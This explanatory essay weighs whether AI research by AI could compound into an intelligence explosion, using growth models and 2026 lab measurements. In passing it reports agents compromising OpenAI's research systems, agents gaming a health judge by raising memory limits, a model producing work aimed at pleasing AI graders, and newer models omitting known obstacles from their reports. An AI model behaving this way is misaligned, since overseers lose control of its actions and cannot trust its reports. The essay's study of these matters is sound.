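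In 2025, the Oxford research group Forethought gave a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. It gave about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Epoch AI was more cautious. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI found that r could be above 1, but that the evidence was imperfect and varied by context.

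### Gains that depend on scale

Estimates of r from past data may also be too high, because some algorithms only become useful in large training runs. Tom Davidson of Forethought gives the example of mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a network processes each input. To use invented numbers, this design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but 4 times as efficient in a run with 100,000 times as much computation. If a company discovers the design and then builds much bigger computers, it will record a large software gain that came partly from the hardware. An AI that improves software on fixed hardware would not get that extra gain.

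How much this matters depends on how companies measure progress. Davidson (2026) gives another invented example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 operations and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a model with the 2026 algorithms using only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

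Davidson concludes that the correction is probably small, since companies seem to compare models only months apart, before training runs have grown much. But r depends on the logarithm of the gain, and in his example the correction would lower r by about a quarter, taking Forethought's central estimate from 1.2 to 0.9. The numbers are only illustrative, but when an estimate is this close to the threshold, even a modest correction changes the conclusion.

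### When research needs computing power

A more serious objection is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. A million brilliant researchers sharing one processor would spend most of their time waiting for it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the computing power needed for experiments from that needed to run the AI researchers and to train the final model. A shortage of any of these, or of people for tasks that AI can't do, could slow progress.

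To include experiments, economists replace research effort R with a formula that combines labour L and experimental computing power C:

R = [w × C^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The weight w reflects how important computing power is, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = C^w × L^(1−w).) Take equal weights, so w = 0.5, and set both inputs to 1 at the start. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and

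R = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/L)

As L grows with C fixed at 1, the second term approaches zero and R approaches 1/0.5 = 2. Even unlimited AI labour would therefore only double research output. The result is very different if the inputs can replace each other more easily.

| AI labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as much | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
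| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

If σ is above 1, whether there is an explosion depends on r, as before. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches a limit while new ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress eventually slows regardless of λ. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They think this is implausible, partly because if it were true, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion.

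Even with a ceiling, a large one-off acceleration is possible. With σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 1/w, where w is the weight on computing power, so if w were 0.1, unlimited labour would raise output tenfold. A company could also raise the ceiling by moving chips from running AI researchers to running experiments.

At σ = 1, extra labour always helps, but less than it would without the need for experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes this assumption for technology in general and gives labour an exponent of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development. An explosion then requires 0.7 × λ to exceed β. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, 0.7 × λ is only 0.84, so each doubling takes about 12% longer than the last instead of 13% less time. AI companies spend unusually heavily on chips, so the exponent for AI research is probably lower still.

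### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the two inputs are good substitutes, companies should respond by using much more computing power per employee.

They did, and the first estimate of σ was 2.58. A σ this high means that if wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, a company will use about 380 times as much compute per employee. This suggests that AI labour could make up for a shortage of chips.

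But the models were growing too, and researchers may learn little about a much larger model from an experiment on a small one. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its biggest model. If computing power per employee rises 380-fold but the biggest model also takes 380 times as much computing power to train, each employee can run no more full-sized experiments than before. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

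The second estimate is hard to rely on because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on computing power for research. They assumed it was always one-third of the amount used for training, a ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The first estimate uses better data but ignores the growth of models. Both use 27 yearly observations, with staff numbers that include people who did no research.

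This is also why the published conclusions differ so much. Forethought's central estimate and Epoch AI's analysis are about how quickly ideas get harder to find, and they point towards an explosion only if labour can keep replacing computing power. Whitfill and Wu ask whether labour can do this, and their answer depends on whether researchers need more chips or more full-sized experiments.

### Could better researchers need fewer experiments?

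Defenders of the explosion hypothesis reply that good researchers get more out of each experiment because they drop bad ideas before testing them and design small tests whose results carry over to large models. If an experiment at one-thousandth of full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu include this multiplier in their formula and show that a constant multiplier doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs. The reply therefore holds only if AI keeps raising the multiplier as it improves.

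Algorithms whose gains grow with scale make this harder. A small test of Davidson's imaginary mixture-of-experts design would show a 10% gain, which a researcher might reasonably ignore, while a full-sized run would show a fourfold gain. A better theory of how gains grow with scale would help, and AI might well discover one, but somebody would still have to check it with some large runs.

Mathematics shows how fast AI research might go without this constraint. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes giving the company's models open mathematical problems for more than a year, until one model suddenly began to produce groundbreaking results. He thinks a similar burst of advances in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, is conceivable as soon as 2027. He acknowledges that AI research relies more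 on experiments than mathematics does, but adds that the field has often overlooked simple insights for years. If many such insights remain, an AI could make a lot of progress with existing chips. However, finding them would not show that later discoveries would need as little compute.

### Friction between a better score and a better model

In March 2026, Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepted that models were already helping to improve themselves but predicted that progress would be closer to linear than explosive. One reason was that agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's prediction error, but a lower error does not necessarily make a model more useful. Much of the work on a leading model goes into gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse at something else.

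The growth model can represent this worry by changing its assumption that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. If research effort grows only with the square root of A, then with λ = 1.2 and β = 1, the exponent on A falls from 0.2 to 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and each doubling takes 32% longer than the last. Research effort could also grow faster than A, because better software can produce cleverer researchers as well as more of them. If it grew as A^1.5, progress would speed up even with λ = 0.7.

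The essay's second source of friction is that agents built on the same model tend to have the same ideas, so the ten-thousandth agent adds very little. This is a reason to expect a lower λ for AI than for people. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project also duplicated each other's ideas, but giving them a few vague starting directions reduced this, so some of the duplication may be easy to avoid.

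Interconnects also predicts that people will remain a bottleneck, because companies won't let AI models decide on their own how to spend billions of dollars of computing power. This is plausible, but it depends on what companies choose, and one that feared falling behind could let models decide.

### A sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

The most striking recent evidence for acceleration is the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models, which the company published with Pachocki's essay. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The mathematical results began with a model at about 0.76.

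*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to loss data. Loss fell at a rate of 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times faster. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one.

This acceleration might be a sign of compounding, but OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and in smaller part to automation. It also says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. OpenAI knows how it spent its money, so its account deserves some weight, but it gives no figures for how much of the acceleration came from investment and how much from automation.

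Outsiders can tell a similar story from public information. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on METR's analysis, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as the result of two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of stored-up human ideas at once, and then used computing power it had been unable to use before. This could produce a sharp bend in the curve without any help from AI.

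The slow years also make the sevenfold figure look more dramatic. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that time, but mostly through reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. For example, Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. A sevenfold acceleration in loss is therefore not a sevenfold acceleration in AI progress. Some of it may be pretraining progress resuming after a stall.

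The measurements may also have problems. OpenAI changed how it splits text into units between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the published numbers correct for this. The set of unseen code was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested the shape of the curve might be an artefact. thezvi doubts this, and the fall since GPT-5.2 is probably too large for such problems to explain all of it.

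### Telling compounding from investment

Other measures also show acceleration, but they are hard to interpret for the same reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which were a new method rather than a feedback loop.

A November 2026 METR study of Anthropic found more direct signs of compounding. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the speed-up and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders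 can't check the part most relevant to this question.

Another explanation, suggested by the blogger nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread of comments begun in 2024), is that Anthropic may have got the same one-off benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. The speed of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have been the cause, and then stayed about the same. The speed of Anthropic's progress doubled in late 2025. METR's investigators had access to much more of Anthropic's evidence than nostalgebraist did, but this explanation fits the public data equally well and doesn't require a feedback loop.

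A loss curve can't separate these explanations, because it records only the result. In the growth equation, progress speeds up whenever research effort does, whether the extra effort comes from better AI or from more money. Davidson proposes that companies train their new algorithms at last year's scale, which would show how much of the gain came from software alone. They would also need to publish how much human work, AI work and experimental computing power went into each advance. Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but a second curve of the same kind does little to answer this question.

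The explanations make different predictions. A backlog of ideas and unused chips would produce a steep fall in loss and then a plateau. Compounding would keep shortening the time to each further gain, even after a company stopped increasing its spending. OpenAI's curve has been steep for only about nine months, and its investment was also producing results during that time, so we can't yet tell which is happening.

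## What limits AI research by AI today: infrastructure, methods or judgement?

Records of researchers' daily work show what is holding AI research back better than loss curves do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published some of these records in 2026, but researchers still disagree about whether the main obstacle is infrastructure, methods or judgement.

### The case for infrastructure

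Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed the Gödel machine, takes the most extreme position. Schlak (2026) quotes him in the Der Spiegel article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* as saying that "the only limits are the speed of light and the available computing power".

Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. It says agents are already good at this, so the pace of research would depend on how many experiments a laboratory can run at once and how soon it gets the results.

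Besides chips, agents need infrastructure that lets them run code without doing damage. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research systems. It shut down the service that ran its isolated training environments, then restored it with heavy restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release.

In August, OpenAI found early evidence that its new Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, so it restricted the model to more secure environments. Over the next week, according to OpenAI, the processing power assigned to Astra-class models in reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but increased use by other models made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI still had the chips, but for a while it didn't have enough secure environments to use them on its best model.

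Safety monitoring also takes computing power. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* reports that OpenAI's monitoring can use about a fifth as much as the agents it monitors.

### The case for methods

If methods are the limit, more chips will mostly let today's agents do more of what they already do. In May 2025, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said in *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics* (Kantrowitz, 2025) that human-level AI might require one or two more breakthroughs. In the same interview, Google co-founder Sergey Brin guessed that better algorithms would matter more than extra computing power. He pointed out that algorithms had mattered more in simulations of gravity, even while chips were improving very quickly.

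Continual learning, which would let a model keep learning from its work after training, may be one missing method. Without it, a model starts each task with the same weights, while a human researcher remembers last month's failed experiments. *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 essay from One Useful Thing, describes this lack of lasting memory as a major reason AI is so much better at some tasks than others. The Decoder reports that a growing number of researchers want a more drastic change, to new architectures, because they consider language models a dead end.

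Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, thinks most of the methods needed already exist. He told Schlak that every obstacle has a solution that only needs refining. He put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Clune also co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that has raised more than $650 million to build such systems, so he has a strong interest in the answer.

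Ordinary files can replace some of the missing memory. ACM SIGOPS's *The Long Game* describes the Self-Defining Operator, a University of Washington system of agents that installs and repairs complex applications. After each repair, the agents record the symptoms, the cause and the fix, and later agents read these notes. The system fixed failures 38% faster when it had notes from an earlier run on the same benchmark, though this made the failures more familiar than new ones would be.

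### The case for judgement

Zitong Yang, the main sceptic in Schlak's article, wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI. He argues that people still have to decide which part of the code an AI should improve, because today's models can't turn an instruction like "develop a superintelligence" into sensible smaller goals. He also thinks models are poor at evaluating their own results, and calls verification "the real gap". If an agent can't tell whether its change is good, its improvement loop may stop after one round.

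A model can also become much more capable without gaining much judgement. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He thinks the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what a user wants, and that it is good at producing work an AI grader will rate highly. This is one blogger's impression, though he reports that most feedback from other users was also negative.

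Engineers respond to poor self-assessment by separating proposing a change from approving it. In the Self-Defining Operator, one agent proposes a repair and another, called the health judge, tests the application and checks that it responds. If the repair fails, the judge summarises what went wrong and a fresh agent tries again.

This separation doesn't catch every bad repair. Agents sometimes raised a program's memory limit instead of fixing the fault that was using up the memory. The application then passed the judge's tests, but its developers would not have wanted that repair. If there are no tests, the judge writes them from a description of the application that other agents wrote. A mistake in that description could therefore affect both the repair and its test.

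Undoing changes also has limits. If an agent turns off password checks for a minute, somebody may copy private data, and turning the checks back on won't undo the copying. Changes like this need approval before the agent makes them.

### What Anthropic measured

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

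In March, Anthropic asked 130 research staff to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

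Since Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, even a mediocre suggestion could look better. In another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose all research consisted of these two kinds of moments, and researchers chose badly in a share p of them. The model would then have the better idea in

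64% × p + 20% × (1 − p)

of all moments. This is above 50% only if p is above 68%, so researchers would have to go wrong more than two-thirds of the time before the model chose better overall. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models faced the same moments. It suggests that this kind of judgement was improving quickly, at least in the opinion of another Claude.

### What OpenAI measured

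OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the company warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

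The working time of OpenAI's agents grew much faster than its models' capabilities did. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents' working time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. On OpenAI's internal version of a capability index from Epoch AI, its models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, though the newest agents may not have had time to affect a finished model.

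| Work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives completion rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents do best at reading and reporting, and worst at building things that have to work inside a large system. They are particularly weak at building evaluation environments, which self-improving systems need most. People have to build what the agents can't, so the agents' limits lead to a shortage of infrastructure.

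One Useful Thing argues that a system is only as functional as its worst components. Suppose a project needed one task of each kind in the table, and success in one didn't affect the others. The chance that agents would complete all five without help is

0.79 × 0.72 × 0.35 × 0.29 × 0.25 = 1.4%

Perfect monitoring would raise this figure only to 1.8%. If agents became as good at writing the code that serves models as they are at monitoring, the figure would rise to 4.6%. Real projects allow retries and human help, but improving the weakest step would usually still help most.

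OpenAI also asked its researchers who had thought of the main ideas behind two recent models. Infobae reports that they credited people with all the ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea.

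### How much are the agents worth?

In another survey, OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, to a separate question about staff, 40% of the team. These answers imply a smaller benefit than Anthropic's fourfold estimate.

Suppose computing power and labour are equally important and can partly replace each other (the σ = 1 case in the growth model). A team that lost 30% of its computing power would then keep √0.7, or 84%, of its output. If the team thinks the agents would just make up for this loss, it must think they raise its output about 1.2 times. The answer about staff implies about 1.3 times. Even if output fell in direct proportion to the computing power or staff lost, the figures would be only 1.4 and 1.7.

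The two surveys used different questions. Anthropic's staff compared working with AI to working without it, while OpenAI's staff may have assumed they would still have older models. Anthropic also asked about each person's output, which can grow faster than a team's if everyone is waiting for the same chips or reviewers.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for the company's new model, concluded in October that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end, but was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that this was a new kind of assessment for Google, so there is no earlier version to compare it with.

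The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind questioned 12 senior staff and tracked its models on an index built from 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. This 30% increase in pace was not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with both a moderate speed-up and none. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

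The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the share of the company's code changes written mostly by AI rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, while the share that people delegated completely rose only from 7.5% to 11.9%. People still had to steer or contribute to the other 88%. Some of those changes presumably needed only a little help, but the contrast shows that being able to write code is very different from being able to work on it unsupervised.

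Individual jobs can also get much faster without a visible effect overall. In April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that one complex code migration had gone six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated*, 2026).

Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* reports that in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August, credited self-improvement with driving the recent leap in the company's models. He gave no details of how it worked, and he also credited decisions made six or seven months earlier, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*.

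Both accounts could be true. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and mid-November, after the period the safety report covered. A steady pace also doesn't prove that AI wasn't helping, because without AI, progress might have slowed as ideas got harder to find. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurements, so the October account is better evidence.

### What each laboratory gains from its answer

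All three companies sell AI models and chose which figures to publish.

| Laboratory | Main measurements | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amount of code, staff estimates, choices of next step | Large gains help it sell Claude and support its case for being able to slow AI development |
| OpenAI | Task success, use of agents, sources of ideas | Large gains help it sell Codex and show progress towards its goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 |
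| Google DeepMind | Progress on 92 tests, delegated code changes, staff opinions | Small gains make a new model look safer, while large ones help justify Alphabet's planned spending of $205 billion in 2026 |

Some of the findings go against these interests, which makes them more convincing than the impressive figures published beside them. OpenAI published a 25% success rate for work that is central to its business, and Anthropic published the 20% result that undermines its own 64%.

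Much of the apparent disagreement also comes from measuring different stages of the work. Anthropic's main figures measure the work that goes into building a model, while Google DeepMind's index measures the resulting models. Work can speed up for months before progress in the models does. The METR study that found capabilities advancing about twice as fast at Anthropic measured something closer to Google DeepMind's index, so the two companies may also have had different experiences.

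### Testing the three explanations

Turing Post reports that, in Lim and colleagues' study of agents that train other models, giving the agents two to eight times as much computing power for their own reasoning helped with easier tasks but made almost no difference to the hardest ones. This suggests that a shortage of computing power does not explain why agents fail at the hardest tasks. Computing power still affects how fast a whole laboratory progresses. Google credited it for Argon's results, and OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments as their supply of chips grew.

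If poor methods were the problem, a better method should help the same model on the same budget, and this has happened several times. Better scaffolds made the difference in two cases: TrainExplorer's list of training strategies made its agent much more likely to change course, and the Self-Defining Operator's notes helped it repair failures faster. OpenAI's agents also doubled their success rate in seven months while still using language models. Agents can clearly improve a lot without a new architecture, though they may still need one later.

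If judgement were the limit, agents should do well when people supply the goal and a reliable test, and worse when they have to choose for themselves. Much of the evidence fits this. Claude made a training program 52 times faster when it had a fixed target and correctness checks. When Lim and colleagues told agents only to reconsider, the agents kept their old strategy, but they successfully carried out a new one when the researchers named it. High-level planning was also a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote, although researchers may have kept that work for themselves.

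Poor judgement doesn't explain every failure, though. The code that serves a model has a fairly clear purpose, yet agents completed only 25% of the tasks involving such code. Some failures may come from unwritten requirements, but others are probably ordinary programming failures that better models or methods will fix.

The evidence points to different limits for different kinds of work. Computing power and safe environments limit how many large experiments a laboratory can run. Programming ability and memory limit what agents can build in a complicated system. Judgement matters most in choosing what to try and deciding whether a result is real.

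### When code gets cheap, review gets expensive

These limits also move. Engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to calculate how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p / s]

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that part has become. Suppose an engineer used to spend four hours writing a change and a colleague spent one hour reviewing it.

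| | Writing | Review | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4 hours | 1 hour | 5 hours | 1 |
| Writing 8 times faster | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 3.3 |
| Writing 16 times faster | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1.25 hours | 4 |
| Writing 8 times faster, review twice as fast | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 5 |

If review takes a fifth of the time spent on code, making the writing eight times faster raises that share to two-thirds. Doubling review speed then saves more time than doubling writing speed again. Anthropic says human code review has already become a new bottleneck. Its staff also now have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue, so choosing among them takes more of their effort.

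OpenAI's researchers could face the same problem. If a person needs an hour to check eight hours of an agent's work, checking 5.7 agent workdays will take most of that person's day. Agents can reduce the checking by explaining their work clearly, but not if they leave things out. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

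Automatic review is an obvious remedy, and Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change to its code. In a test on old changes, the company found that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This is useful because people had missed all of those bugs, but most would still have gone undetected. Claude also writes most of the new code, so it may miss its own mistakes when reviewing. To find out how often this happens, Anthropic would need people to keep checking a sample of the changes Claude approves.
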